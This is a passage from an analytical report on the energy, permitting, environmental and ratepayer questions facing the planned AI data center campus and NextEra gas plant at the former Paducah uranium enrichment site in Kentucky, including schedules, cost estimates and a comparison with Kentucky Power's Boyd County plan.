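| Order turbines | About four years to delivery | By the end of 2026, for delivery in late 2030 |
| Sign an interconnection agreement | About three years from application | By the end of 2029 |
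| Obtain an air permit | 12 to 18 months from application | Apply by the end of 2027 |
| Obtain siting approval | Four to six months from a complete application | Apply by late 2028 |
| Prepare the site | About six months | First half of 2029 |
| Build the plant | About two and a half years | Mid-2029 to the end of 2031 |
| Test it | About six months | First half of 2032 |

Many of these steps can overlap, but some depend on others. NextEra cannot finish its air permit application until it knows which turbines it will use and where they will stand. Before the plant starts commercial service, crews test each turbine by firing it, connecting it to the grid and checking its output and emissions.

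NextEra's schedule is realistic but has little slack, judging by LG&E and KU's plans for new gas units. The two utilities applied in February 2025 to build two 645 MW units and expected to open one in 2030 and the other in 2031, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Kentucky utilities request approval for 1.2GW natural gas and 400MW BESS*. That is five to six years from application to operation, at sites that already have power plants. NextEra has about the same time, counting from its selection in July 2026, to build three times the capacity of either unit on a site it has not chosen.

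The Associated Press story, which West Kentucky Star ran as *Federal government to turn western Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, repeated the department's completion date of 2031, not the companies' 2032. Both dates could be right for the gas plant if crews finished building it in late 2031 and tested it over the next few months. But NextEra Energy and its partners gave 2032 for the whole campus, so the two schedules may differ.

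### Turbines and the cost of the plant

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. In December 2025, GE Vernova expected to end the year with about 80 GW of orders and reservations, stretching into 2029. It planned to produce about 20 GW a year from mid-2026, so the backlog equaled roughly four years of production. The wait has probably not shortened since, because data center developers have kept announcing gas plants.

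A developer can pay a deposit to reserve a production slot for a gas turbine before having a site or permit. A large buyer like NextEra can then assign the turbine to whichever project is ready first. Paducah would need about three of the largest gas turbines, each with its own steam turbine.

NextEra had enough turbines for its gas program in April 2026, according to Energy Central, but the program has grown since. When the company set its goal of 15 GW for data center hubs, it planned to add 4 to 8 GW of gas generation by 2032, the news site Catenaa reported. Its three federal hubs in Texas and Pennsylvania alone now total 16.5 GW. NextEra has not announced a turbine order or reservation for Paducah. If it has no spare turbines and must wait behind existing orders, a 2032 opening will be hard to achieve.

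The cost is equally uncertain. LG&E and KU estimated that their two units would cost $2.798 billion, including transmission work, States Newsroom reported when the state approved them in 2025. At the same cost per gigawatt, 2 GW at Paducah would cost about $4.3 billion. NextEra's 2026 budget for Pennsylvania implies about twice as much, $8 billion to $9 billion. The Pennsylvania budget may cover more equipment, and the Kentucky utilities planned their units before the latest rise in turbine prices. A new plant at Paducah would probably cost more per gigawatt than the utilities' units, because NextEra would be starting without an existing power station.

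A Brookfield spokesperson told the Associated Press that about 30% of the project's $100 billion would go toward building the data center and power equipment. The rest would buy servers, chips and other computing equipment. The gas plant would therefore take 14% to 30% of the $30 billion construction budget, which also has to cover the batteries and data center buildings.

### The air permit

NextEra needs an air permit from Kentucky's Energy and Environment Cabinet wherever it builds the plant. A combined-cycle plant counts as a major source of pollution if it can emit more than 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. With modern controls, 2 GW of combined-cycle units running all year would emit roughly 400 tons of nitrogen oxides.

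For a major source, the developer has to show that it will use the best pollution controls available at a reasonable cost. It also has to model how the emissions would spread and add to pollution from existing sources, which at Paducah include TVA's Shawnee coal plant, a few miles from the campus. The model may also have to cover the Mingo Wilderness in Missouri, about 75 miles to the west, because federal law gives the air there extra protection.

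The cabinet then publishes a draft permit for public comment. The Clean Air Act gives the cabinet a year to decide after it receives a complete application, but developers often spend months answering questions before regulators call it complete. NextEra does not appear to have applied by early December 2026. Brookfield would also need a permit for any large set of diesel backup generators at the data center.

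Developers have traditionally had to wait for this permit before pouring foundations. In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency said it would change its rules so that companies could start earlier on parts of a project that emit nothing. The change could save NextEra a few months, but the company would lose the money it spent on early work if the state refused the permit.

### Kentucky's siting board

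Kentucky has a separate approval process for merchant plants, which sell power wholesale at prices that the Public Service Commission does not set. A company needs a construction certificate from the state's siting board before it builds a merchant plant of 10 MW or more. The board consists of the Public Service Commission's members, two members of the governor's cabinet and two local members.

LG&E and KU applied to the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2025) instead of the siting board because their customers pay for their plants through regulated rates. They had to show a public need for the gas units as well as suitable sites, and the case took about eight months. NextEra would not have to prove a need to the siting board, which considers noise, traffic, nearby property values, the local economy and the effect on transmission lines. State law gives the board four months to decide, or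 six if it holds a hearing.

The law also requires the plant's exhaust stacks to stand at least 1,000 feet from neighboring properties, and its generating equipment at least 2,000 feet from a residential neighborhood, school, hospital or nursing home. Local rules can replace these distances, and the board can grant exceptions. The partners expect the gas site to cover 200 acres. A square site of that size would be about 2,950 feet on each side, leaving a central area of about 21 acres for the stacks. That is enough room for three units, but NextEra could not use a long, narrow site without an exception.

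The board has less experience with gas plants than with solar farms. In April 2025 it approved a 75 MW gas plant in Madisonville, with conditions, and seven weeks later it corrected the order to include a revised pipeline route, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission docket. NextEra's plant would be about 27 times that size. NextEra would probably need to settle its pipeline route before the board could judge the effects on neighbors.

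NextEra has dealt with the board before on its solar projects. The Kentucky Siting Board's *Electronic Application of Sebree Solar II, LLC for a Certificate to Construct* (2026) concerns a 150 MW solar farm in Henderson County. The case dates from 2022. In April 2026 the developer, which planned to bring in an outside investor, asked the board to rule that the deal needed no approval or, failing that, to approve it. NextEra could face the same question at Paducah if it sold part of the gas plant to raise money.

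It is less certain whether batteries need a certificate, because the law covers plants that generate electricity and batteries only store it. Another solar developer, Weirs Creek, asked to transfer part of its certificate to a battery company, and the Kentucky Siting Board (2026) took up the request in February. A battery can therefore fall under the board's authority when it is part of a larger generating project. NextEra needs to know soon whether the Paducah batteries require a certificate, since it hopes to start operating them in 2028.

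Some of those batteries may not be in Kentucky. By mid-June, NextEra had asked the Kentucky Public Service Commission to support three batteries, but no gas plant, for MISO's fast-track grid studies. Two of the three, Merom and Sandcut, share names with communities in western Indiana, more than 100 miles from Paducah. A Kentucky regulator would normally vouch only for demand in Kentucky, so NextEra may intend the batteries for the campus. If Merom and Sandcut are in Indiana, they would need approvals there instead.

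### Federal land or private land nearby

The Department of Energy expects the power plants to be "at or near" the campus. If NextEra builds on private land nearby, it will need the usual state and local approvals. It is less clear which state and local rules apply on land leased from the federal government.

| Approval | On leased federal land | On private land nearby |
|---|---|---|
| State air permit | Required | Required |
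| Siting board certificate | Probably required, but open to dispute | Required |
| County zoning approval | May not apply | Applies |
| Federal environmental review | Required in some form for the lease | Required only for a federal permit or other federal decision |

Leasing federal land does not free a private company from state environmental law. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest, but it assumed that a state could not impose its own land-use plan there. Kentucky's siting law mixes environmental regulation with land-use planning, because the siting board considers noise and environmental history as well as zoning and distances from neighbors. NextEra could avoid a dispute over whether the law applies by voluntarily applying for a certificate.

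Greater Paducah Economic Development, the local development agency, points out that the federal land has been zoned for heavy industry for decades. The zoning helps Brookfield, whose data center would definitely be on that land, but not NextEra if the gas plant goes on farmland across the road.

The Department of Energy must also consider the environmental effects of leasing the land. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, it can find that the lease belongs to a category of actions that normally cause no significant harm and need no detailed study. It can instead write a short environmental assessment, which has a one-year deadline, or a full environmental impact statement, which has a two-year deadline. The department does not appear to have published a finding, assessment or statement for the campus by early December.

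A two-year study starting in 2027 would end in 2029, after the data center's earliest opening date, which gives the department a strong reason to choose a shorter review. President Trump also told agencies in July 2025 to look for ways to exempt data centers from detailed studies. If the power plants were on private land, the department might treat them as a separate project and leave most of their effects out of its review. The Supreme Court made that easier in 2025 when it ruled, in a case about a Utah railway, that agencies need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place. Opponents could still argue that the campus and its dedicated power plants are one project.

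Byron Gary, an attorney at the environmental law group Kentucky Resources Council, told the Associated Press that his organization would watch for attempts by the department to get around permitting. The project partners have promised a "rigorous review" under local, state and federal requirements before any regulator approves their water use. This addresses only part of Gary's concern, because the partners have not said what kind of federal review they expect for the lease.

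### The demand for an independent study

Protect McCracken County, a group that includes people living next to the federal site, wants an independent study of the data center together with two uranium enrichment projects planned nearby. General Matter has leased land at the old plant for one, and Global Laser Enrichment plans the other in the area. Erica Moore, who helped start the group, said that it does not oppose development in general but that "nobody's doing" such a study (Niemeyer, 2026, *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah’s former nuclear plant*). She had earlier suggested to county officials that the companies share the cost of the study.

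Paducah's mayor, George Bray, replied that an independent study was not "really in the cards". He said the federal government controls the site and that it was unclear who would pay for a study or choose the firm. He thought local regulation and oversight could still protect residents. The developers say they are working on technical and environmental analyses and will hold public meetings.

The group wants to know the combined effects of all three projects on the same river, roads and groundwater, and neither reply fully meets that request. The developers' analyses will cover their own project. Bray is right about the practical difficulty, but the companies could solve it by paying into a fund and letting the county or a university choose the researchers. An environmental impact statement from the department would also have to consider combined effects.

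Local opponents have already shown they will go to court or to regulators. In August, Operle (2026) reported in *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* that a Kentucky environmental group was appealing after federal nuclear regulators rejected its attempt to stop the laser plant's licensing. A similar challenge to the campus lease or the gas plant's air permit could take a year or more, although construction can often continue during a case.

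### Contaminated land and the cleanup

The enrichment plant left hazardous and radioactive waste in the soil and groundwater. In 1994, the Environmental Protection Agency put the site on its Superfund list of the most contaminated places in the country. The main groundwater pollutants are trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent linked to cancer, and technetium-99, a radioactive by-product of nuclear reactors. Investigators found both in nearby residential wells in 1988, and the Department of Energy has since supplied affected homes with piped water.

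The Department of Energy expects the cleanup to finish in 2065 and cost about $17 billion. It still has to demolish buildings, take apart the uranium enrichment equipment and treat the groundwater. If the gas plant opens in 2032, cleanup will continue nearby for another 33 years, possibly longer than the plant runs.

According to the Department of Energy, Tim Walsh, who runs its cleanup program, said at the announcement event that the cleanup was proceeding "with urgency" while the department redeveloped its sites. Cleanup and redevelopment can proceed together if the 785 leased acres are clean enough to build on. Much of the 3,550-acre site was a buffer around the factory, and roughly 2,000 acres are in a state wildlife area. The department has not published a map showing where the leased land lies relative to buried waste or the polluted groundwater.

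The department usually leases land at its former weapons sites under a law that adds another safeguard for Superfund sites. Before signing a lease, the department must ask the Environmental Protection Agency to agree that the land's condition and the lease terms are safe. If the agency does not reply within 60 days, the department can go ahead.

Contamination could affect construction even where the surface is clean. Builders often pump water out of deep excavations, and pumping near polluted groundwater can draw it in a new direction. Gary said developers would have to be careful when building on the site and when taking any water from beneath it. The polluted groundwater has spread beyond the federal site toward the Ohio River, so private land could be affected too. NextEra would need to test soil and groundwater at any site in that direction before designing the foundations.

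### Water use

The partners expect the gas plant and data center together to use less than 5 million gallons of water a day. They describe this as "less than 20%" of the 30 million gallons a day that the enrichment plant's designers allowed for, which is correct, since 5 million is about 17% of 30 million. Greater Paducah Economic Development misstated the comparison when it announced that the project would use "20% less water" than the old plant, which would be 24 million gallons a day.

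The river has more than enough water for the project. The local agency puts its flow past the site at 130 to 190 billion gallons a day. The Paducah American Energy Hub's answers to residents give a range that starts at 10 billion gallons a day, and even at that rate the project would take only 0.05% of the flow.

The gas plant seems less likely to stay below the project-wide limit of 5 million gallons a day. A typical combined-cycle plant with cooling towers evaporates about 200 gallons of water per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 2 GW of gas generation would evaporate about 9.6 million gallons a day at full power, and about 5.8 million even at 60% of full power.

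NextEra could meet the limit by cooling some or all of the steam with air instead of water. Air cooling works less well in hot weather, so the plant could lose a few percent of its output on summer afternoons. A 5% loss would be 0.1 GW, half the margin between the plant's capacity and the campus's maximum demand. NextEra could also save water by using simple-cycle gas turbines, but they would burn more fuel. The 5 million gallon figure therefore suggests a design choice that the company has not announced.

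When the partners wrote their answers to residents, NextEra was still studying water supplies and had not chosen a source or decided whether to use the old river water plant. A gas plant some distance from the campus would need its own pipeline. The partners have not said whether "use" means all the water they take from the river or only the part that evaporates.

The data center is a smaller concern. Its closed-loop system would circulate the same water and need only small amounts to replace losses.

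Protect McCracken County is also worried about water quality, which a comparison of the project's water use with the river's flow does not address. The group says that about 5 million people downstream drink from the Ohio River and that no independent study has examined how the projects would affect them. Cooling towers release some water containing concentrated salts and treatment chemicals, and NextEra would need a state discharge permit that limits both.

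### Noise

The gas plant would probably run day and night to supply the campus, making noise the whole time. The data center's noise would come mainly from its cooling equipment. The partners say they will model the sound from both facilities before construction. For the data center, they also promise to test the noise after construction and monitor it for compliance with local ordinances.

The developers have not given a noise limit in decibels or a distance to the nearest home, and they could hardly do so for the gas plant before choosing its site. Air cooling would save water but could make the plant louder, because it needs rows of large fans. NextEra can reduce the noise with slower fans, barriers and more distance from homes, and the siting board could require such measures as a condition of its certificate.

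### Governor Beshear's complaint

Two days after the announcement, James (2026) reported in *Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project* that Kentucky's Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, said he had not been kept informed. Beshear later said the Trump administration had not briefed him on the project's scope, according to the Washington Examiner's *Beshear says Trump did not brief him before Kentucky data center plan* (2026). He reminded the developers that they would need him, saying in a television interview, "You can't operate without an air or water permit" (Hoptown Chronicle, *Does Beshear’s data center executive order have ‘teeth’ without state law*).

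The developers do not appear to have answered him publicly. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who lobbied for the project, said in the Department of Energy announcement that the local and state officials he spoke to had been "strongly supportive". He did not name the state officials.

On 6 August, a week after the announcement, Beshear signed an executive order directing the Energy and Environment Cabinet to deny permits to data centers that would harm air quality, water supplies, federally protected wetlands or natural resources (Niemeyer, 2026, *Beshear issues executive order to protect against ‘harmful impacts’ of data centers*). Developers must also give the cabinet an energy plan. Beshear said the order "doesn't say yes to any data center" and left that choice to local governments, according to the Kentucky Association of Counties. At Paducah, however, the federal government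 owns the land and chose the developers.

The order may be weaker than it sounds. The Kentucky Resources Council supports the order's aims but pointed out that state agencies have only the powers the law gives them. David Osborne, the Republican speaker of the Kentucky House, said it lacked "real enforcement mechanisms", according to Z93 Country's *‘We have to go further’* (2026). Any gas plant makes the air somewhat worse, and air pollution law allows that within limits. If the cabinet refused a permit to a plant that met those limits, NextEra would have good grounds to appeal. NextEra might also argue that a separate power plant is not a data center, although a cabinet spokesperson said "all related projects" must follow the order.

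State lawmakers may replace the order with a law. A data center bill, the Kentucky General Assembly's *HB 593* (2026), passed the House but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Josh Bray, promised a new bill for the first week of the 2027 session. HB 593 would have exempted data centers on Department of Energy sites from its rules on electric service. If Bray keeps that exemption, the new bill's rules on electric service would not cover Paducah.

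Governor Beshear's term ends in December 2027, about when NextEra would need to apply for the gas plant's air permit, so the next governor's appointees would probably decide whether to grant it.

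## Power for the campus between 2028 and 2032

The Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet lists 2028 as the earliest opening date for the data center and 2032 for the gas plant. If both open on those dates, the campus will run for about four years without the plant. During that time, other power plants will have to generate all the electricity the campus uses, including any stored in the batteries.

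The partners have not said how much computing would start in 2028 or which power plants would supply it. According to the fact sheet, new resources "will be added over time in clearly defined stages", without "sudden strains on energy infrastructure", but the partners have not published the stages.

The gap could be shorter than four years. Both dates are the earliest possible, and if the data center slipped to 2030 while the gas plant opened on time in 2032, the gap would be only two years. Builders can also run a combined-cycle plant's gas turbines before they finish its steam turbine, which sometimes makes part of the output available a year early. But the gas plant is more likely to be late than the data center, because it needs more permits and has no announced site.

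### What a 500 MW first phase would need

A first phase of 500 MW is a reasonable assumption. The Department of Energy's site lead said in 2025 that the site could support slightly more, and the developer TeraWulf plans a first phase of the same size at a campus in eastern Kentucky.

The Paducah campus would use 4.4 TWh a year if it ran constantly at 500 MW. At an assumed market price of $45 a megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $197 million a year. Over four years, the campus would use 17.5 TWh, as much as the finished gas plant could generate in one year at full power.

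Big Rivers would also need accredited capacity for the campus. MISO holds an auction each spring in which utilities can buy any capacity they lack for the year starting in June. The table shows what capacity for a 500 MW load would cost, based on MISO's 2026 reserve targets and the 2025 auction prices for the northern and central parts of the region, which include Kentucky.

| Season | Accredited capacity needed | 2025 auction price per MW-day | Cost for the season |
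|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 540 MW | $666.50 | $33.1 million |
| Fall | 558 MW | $91.60 | $4.7 million |
| Winter | 595 MW | $33.20 | $1.8 million |
| Spring | 617 MW | $69.88 | $4.0 million |

The capacity costs about $43.5 million a year in total, which adds roughly $10 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. At 2024 auction prices, the same capacity would have cost about $4 million. Prices jumped in 2025 partly because MISO adopted a sloping demand curve, which raises the price steadily as the region's spare capacity shrinks. Under the old rules, the price usually stayed low until a shortage was close. A 2028 budget based on any single year's auction could be wrong by a factor of ten.

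### Buying from the regional market

The partners have not confirmed any source of interim power, but the MISO market is the most likely. Big Rivers already buys power there for Block Mining, and TeraWulf says Big Rivers will do the same for the 482 MW data center TeraWulf is building at the old aluminum smelter in Hancock County. If Paducah started with 500 MW, Big Rivers would be buying power for nearly 1 GW of data centers, slightly more than the generating capacity it owns.

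Brookfield could also ask to buy its own power in MISO through an affiliate and have the local cooperative deliver it as a retail service, which would keep Big Rivers out of the trading. Big Rivers Electric Corporation (2026) told the state commission that the smelter's former owner, Century Aluminum, had used this arrangement. However, Big Rivers dropped this model in its contract with TeraWulf, and the partners say that Big Rivers would provide the wholesale service at Paducah.

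MISO could probably supply a first phase of 500 MW, which would use about 12% of the region's margin above its summer 2026 target. The full 1.8 GW would be much harder to supply, especially because other data centers will be drawing on the same margin.

Power supply looks tight from 2028 to 2032, particularly at the start. The reliability organization NERC put MISO in its highest risk category in its 2024 and 2025 long-term assessments, because old plants were closing and demand was growing faster than new plants could open. MISO's fast-track program should help, but its long deadlines mean that many of the new plants will probably open in 2030 or later, after the Paducah campus has started drawing power.

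Some relief may come from coal plants that stay open longer than their owners planned. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered Michigan's Campbell coal plant, which is in MISO, to keep running past its closing date, and it has renewed the order several times. Such orders preserve existing capacity but don't add any for new customers.

A zone can run short of capacity even when the region as a whole has enough. In the 2024 auction, fall capacity cost $15 a megawatt-day in most of MISO but almost $720 in Missouri's zone, which had a shortage. The zone that includes Big Rivers already imports capacity. If its imports reached the limit of what the lines can carry, its price would rise above the rest of the region's, and Big Rivers would pay that higher price for the campus.

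Power bought on the market also has to reach the site. LINK nky (2026) reported that data center developers are seeking out Kentucky's idle industrial sites for their existing lines and substations. But the large switchyards at Paducah are out of service, so the need for new transmission could limit the first phase more than the power supply does.

### Big Rivers' plants and other generators

Big Rivers' own plants could supply the campus with energy but hardly any capacity. Big Rivers owns the 417 MW Wilson coal plant, two units at Green station totaling 454 MW, and a 65 MW gas turbine at Reid station. It needs nearly all of this capacity when its members' demand peaks. When demand is lower, the Green units may have output to spare. They are old coal boilers that Big Rivers converted to gas in 2022, and plants of that type typically burn around 70% more gas per megawatt-hour than a new combined-cycle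 plant. MISO already runs them whenever the market price covers their cost, so assigning their output to the campus would mostly change who is paid for it.

A contract with another company's plant could fix the price of power for several years, but it would add to the region's supply only if the plant would otherwise have closed or had not yet been built. When Big Rivers buys the output of a plant that was going to run anyway, the plant's previous customers have to get power elsewhere.

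TVA's Shawnee coal plant is the closest large generator, but TVA is unlikely to sell power to the campus. It operates outside MISO, demand in its own region is growing, and federal law largely confines its sales to the area it served in 1957. It is legally unclear whether that area includes the enrichment site, which TVA was supplying at the time.

NextEra could be the seller itself. It is one of the country's largest builders of solar farms, which usually take less time to build than gas plants. A campus using 4.4 TWh a year would need about 2 GW of solar panels to generate that much, and would still depend on other plants at night. NextEra has announced no solar project for Paducah.

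### Temporary turbines

Some AI developers have brought in small gas turbines to start computing before a full grid connection was ready. The best-known case is Elon Musk's xAI in Memphis. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines there in 2025 and accused the company of running them without permits. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them, totaling 247 MW.

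At Paducah, a 500 MW phase would take about 17 turbines of 30 MW each, plus a few spares. At the simple-turbine rate in the earlier fuel estimate, the phase would burn about 114,000 million Btu of gas a day. At $4.60 per million Btu, fuel alone would cost about $44 per megawatt-hour, roughly the price assumed above for market power, which requires no separate fuel purchase.

The pipeline is a bigger obstacle because NextEra would need a gas connection by 2028, about four years before the permanent plant requires it, and has not announced a route. The temporary turbines would also need a state air permit. They could still serve as a backup for a few hundred hours a year, perhaps burning oil from tanks, but they are poorly suited to be the main supply in 2028. The partners have not mentioned using them.

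### Batteries charged from the grid

The batteries are the only equipment the partners expect to have by 2028. They could meet most or all of the campus's capacity requirement in its first phase, but they could not supply its energy. Under MISO's present rules, about 620 MW of four-hour batteries would cover a 500 MW load in every season. If the batteries received only half credit under MISO's new method, NextEra would need about 1.2 GW, which is less than half of what it plans. NextEra made much the same argument to the state commission for its Tradewater battery.

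The full set of batteries, with four hours of storage, could run a 500 MW campus for almost 21 hours, but the fact sheet does not specify how many would open in 2028. The Tradewater battery is now 155 MW, so it alone could supply less than a third of the first phase's power.

Charging the batteries at night would also increase the campus's off-peak demand. Suppose the batteries ran the whole 500 MW phase for six hours each afternoon and evening, then recharged over 12 hours. They would need about 3.5 GWh of charge to deliver 3 GWh. While they recharged, the lines into Paducah would have to carry nearly 800 MW, 60% more than the campus itself used. That exceeds the roughly 500 MW that the department's site lead described, so Big Rivers would need to have strengthened the connection by then.

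### Kentucky Power's plan for Boyd County

Kentucky Power, an American Electric Power subsidiary with about 162,000 customers in 20 eastern Kentucky counties, faces the same problem and has already filed a plan for it. TeraWulf wants the utility to supply its Muskie Data Campus, a 1 GW project in a Boyd County industrial park. According to Rallies' investor summary, *TeraWulf Secures 1GW Kentucky Data Campus with Redundant 345kV Substation*, the first 500 MW would start in the second half of 2028 and the rest by the second half of 2030.

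Kentucky Power first looked for a plant that someone else owned or was developing. In August 2026, it used its *KPCO 2026 RFP* to invite offers of up to 800 MW from combined-cycle plants in Kentucky that it could buy or contract with. On 13 November, it asked the Public Service Commission for permission to build one itself, which suggests it received no better offer.

The new plant would stand at Kentucky Power's Big Sandy site in Lawrence County and open in 2031. The Louisville Focal's *Kentucky Power Seeks Approval for $2.8 Billion Gas Plant* (2026) puts the cost at $2.81 billion and the capacity at up to 769 MW, while Kentucky Power's website lists 760 MW. In its application, the utility compares the plant with a smaller gas turbine and with renewable energy, and concludes that the data center's near-constant demand calls for "a more energy dense resource". Kentucky Power's press release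 did not identify a gas supply, but according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Data Center Pulls M-U Gas to New 760 MW Plant* (2026), the gas would most likely come from Appalachian wells through TC Energy's Columbia pipeline.

Until 2031, Kentucky Power would buy power from fossil fuel plants elsewhere. In June, WEKU (2026) described one option, a contract with the utility that owns half of the Mitchell coal plant in West Virginia. Kentucky Power owns the other half. WEKU's *A Kentucky data center’s backstop to meet energy needs* (Tate, 2026) describes the arrangement that emerged in November, a two-year agreement under which Kentucky Power would buy capacity from two coal plants in Ohio and Indiana. Both plants are 71 years old, older than Mitchell, and belong to the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation. A group of utilities formed the corporation in the 1950s to power the Portsmouth enrichment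 plant in Ohio, the counterpart of the one at Paducah.

The two-year agreement may be too short. If it began when the first computers started in late 2028, it would end in late 2030, before the gas plant opened. Kentucky Power could extend it or buy elsewhere, but PJM, the regional market it belongs to, is short of capacity. PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2027 cleared at its price cap of about $333 a megawatt-day and still left the region 6.6 GW below its target.

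The gas plant would not end the purchases either, unless Kentucky Power's older plants covered the shortfall. A 760 MW plant running at 85% of its maximum output would generate about 5.7 TWh a year, while a constant 1 GW load would use 8.8 TWh.

Kentucky Power says its other customers would save money overall. TeraWulf would pay about $100 million over ten years toward residential winter bills, or roughly $26 per household per winter month, and the utility estimates more than $500 million in other savings on fixed costs. Alex Vaughn, an American Electric Power vice president, testified that the plant would not raise current customers' rates, because it would save fuel and the data center would bring in more revenue. The commission has not yet tested those estimates.

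| | Boyd County | Paducah |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | 1 GW | Up to 1.8 GW |
| First computing load | Second half of 2028 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Gas plant | 760 to 769 MW, opening in 2031 | Up to 2 GW, opening in 2032 at the earliest |
| Owner of the gas plant | Kentucky Power, through regulated rates | NextEra, through contracts or market sales |
| Interim supply | Purchased power, including capacity from two coal plants | Not announced |
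| Batteries | None announced | Up to 2.6 GW |
| Application to the state commission | Filed in November 2026 | Not announced |

Paducah has the advantage in equipment. Its batteries could meet capacity requirements that Kentucky Power has to meet with old coal plants, and its gas plant would be larger than the load it serves. Kentucky Power is ahead in nearly everything else. It has a named site, a price and an interim supplier whose largest owner is Kentucky Power's parent company. Big Rivers has no affiliate with spare coal plants.

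The filing also gives a better guide to what the Paducah plant might cost. At Kentucky Power's price per gigawatt, 2 GW would cost about $7.3 billion, compared with $4.3 billion at the price of the units LG&E and KU applied for less than two years earlier. NextEra's Pennsylvania budget implies a figure not much higher than Kentucky Power's.

### If the gas plant is late, smaller or cancelled

If the gas plant is delayed once the campus is running, the interim arrangement would last longer and require buying much more power, up to 15.8 TWh a year at the campus's full 1.8 GW. At that volume, if market power cost $10 a megawatt-hour more than the gas plant's power, a one-year delay would add about $158 million to the bill. If market power were cheaper, the delay would save money on energy but still leave MISO without a plant it had been expecting.

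A smaller plant would make part of the gap permanent. The partners promised "up to" 2 GW, so NextEra could build a single 1 GW unit and still keep that promise. The campus would then need another 0.8 GW at full load, or about 7 TWh a year, even with that unit running at full output.

NextEra could also plausibly cancel the gas plant, though this is less likely. By 2029 or 2030 the campus would have tenants, a working grid connection and several years of experience buying power from the market. If turbine prices had risen further, NextEra might decide that the plant was no longer worth building and keep only the batteries, which can earn money without it. Regulators would have little leverage by then, because shutting down a working data center would eliminate jobs and reduce tax revenue. They would be under pressure to let it keep buying from the market.

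Brookfield has a strong reason to prevent this because its tenants will want a secure supply for decades. NextEra also has a reputation to protect with other data center customers. Those incentives help, but contract terms agreed before the first computers start would give firmer protection.

The most direct protection would tie the campus's growth to new supply. The power service agreement could allow 500 MW in 2028, for example, and permit more only as new accredited capacity entered service. The Public Service Commission could then enforce the promise of "clearly defined stages." Brookfield might object that a late gas plant would leave finished buildings empty, but it could require NextEra to pay damages for each month of delay or to supply replacement power at the agreed price.

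The agreement could also require the campus to reduce its demand when the grid is short of power. The Paducah batteries could cover the first hours of a cut, so the requirement would disrupt the campus less than it would disrupt a data center without storage.

Kentucky Power's standard terms require customers of 150 MW or more to sign for 20 years, pay for at least 90% of the capacity they request and pay exit fees if they leave early. The same minimum at Paducah would commit the campus to paying for at least 1.62 GW. This would make the gas plant easier for NextEra to finance, but it would not oblige NextEra to build it. The commission does not set NextEra's construction schedule, so its best chance to secure that obligation is during its review of the power service agreement, before the campus opens.

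## Who pays for the power plants and grid upgrades

NextEra Energy and its partners made two different promises about electric bills in their July release. John Ketchum promised "not a dollar of added cost on an existing customer's electric bill". Elsewhere, the partners promised only to shield "current residential and small-business" ratepayers, which leaves out the large industrial customers on Big Rivers' system.

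Either version can be true only if the campus pays for its generation and grid upgrades, and keeps paying if it shrinks or closes. Its demand also must not raise the market price that other customers pay. The developers say their surplus power will lower that price.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March 2026, the day it was published. They promised to build, bring or buy the new generation their data centers need and to pay its full cost, along with the cost of any new power lines and substations. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay for the power set aside for them whether or not they use it.

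Neither Brookfield nor NextEra was among those seven companies. The Paducah American Energy Hub says only that the partners designed the project "to comply with" the pledge. A future tenant might be a signer, but its promise would not bind the landlord or the power supplier.

The pledge is voluntary and has no penalty for breaking it. A Kentucky customer whose bill went up could not use it to get a refund. Its terms would become enforceable at Paducah if the partners wrote them into the power service agreement and the Public Service Commission approved the agreement.

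### What the power equipment might cost

The partners have not published a price for the gas plant or the batteries. The gas plant's cost in the table is estimated from other projects' costs per kilowatt. The battery estimate uses an assumed cost of $200 to $450 per kilowatt-hour of storage, a wide range because import tariffs have made battery prices hard to predict.

| Equipment | Basis | Cost per kilowatt | Total |
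|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW gas plant | LG&E and KU's units, 2025 | $2,170 | $4.3 billion |
| 2 GW gas plant | Kentucky Power's plant, 2026 | $3,650 | $7.3 billion |
| 2 GW gas plant | NextEra's Pennsylvania budget, 2026 | $3,950 to $4,530 | $7.9 to $9.1 billion |
| 2.6 GW of batteries | Two hours of storage | $400 to $900 | $1.0 to $2.3 billion |
| 2.6 GW of batteries | Four hours of storage | $800 to $1,800 | $2.1 to $4.7 billion |

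The total cost ranges from about $5 billion to $14 billion, excluding transmission lines and the gas pipeline. Using Kentucky Power's price and four-hour batteries, which seem the most realistic assumptions, the total is $9 billion to $12 billion.

The cost of the power equipment fits within the $30 billion, or 30% of the $100 billion, that Brookfield's spokesperson assigned to construction. TeraWulf expects its data center buildings in Hancock County to cost $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt of computing capacity. At that rate, the buildings for Paducah's 1.2 GW would cost about $12 billion. Buildings and power equipment together would cost $17 billion to $26 billion, leaving at least $4 billion for other construction.

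The $100 billion may cover a larger program in which Paducah is only the first investment. The partners call Paducah a "$100 billion privately-funded project", but in the same release Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, calls the site "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure".

### Paying for the generation

The developers have a good argument that existing utility customers would not pay to build the power plant. NextEra would own the plant and has no captive customers in Kentucky to charge for it. Big Rivers would not have to borrow for the plant or add it to the assets its members pay for.

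According to West Kentucky Star, Byron Gary of the Kentucky Resources Council told the Associated Press that his group wants to be certain that ordinary ratepayers will not subsidize the power plants or transmission upgrades. Whether ratepayers could end up doing so depends largely on who signs NextEra's contract and how the campus's money reaches the company.

If Brookfield or its tenants sign a long-term contract for the plant's output, Big Rivers can buy the campus's power in the MISO market and charge the campus for it. NextEra would sell the plant's output into the same market, and Brookfield would make up any difference between the market price and the price it had agreed with NextEra. Big Rivers' members would have no obligation to NextEra. If Big Rivers signs the contract instead, it will owe NextEra money even in months when the campus does not pay.

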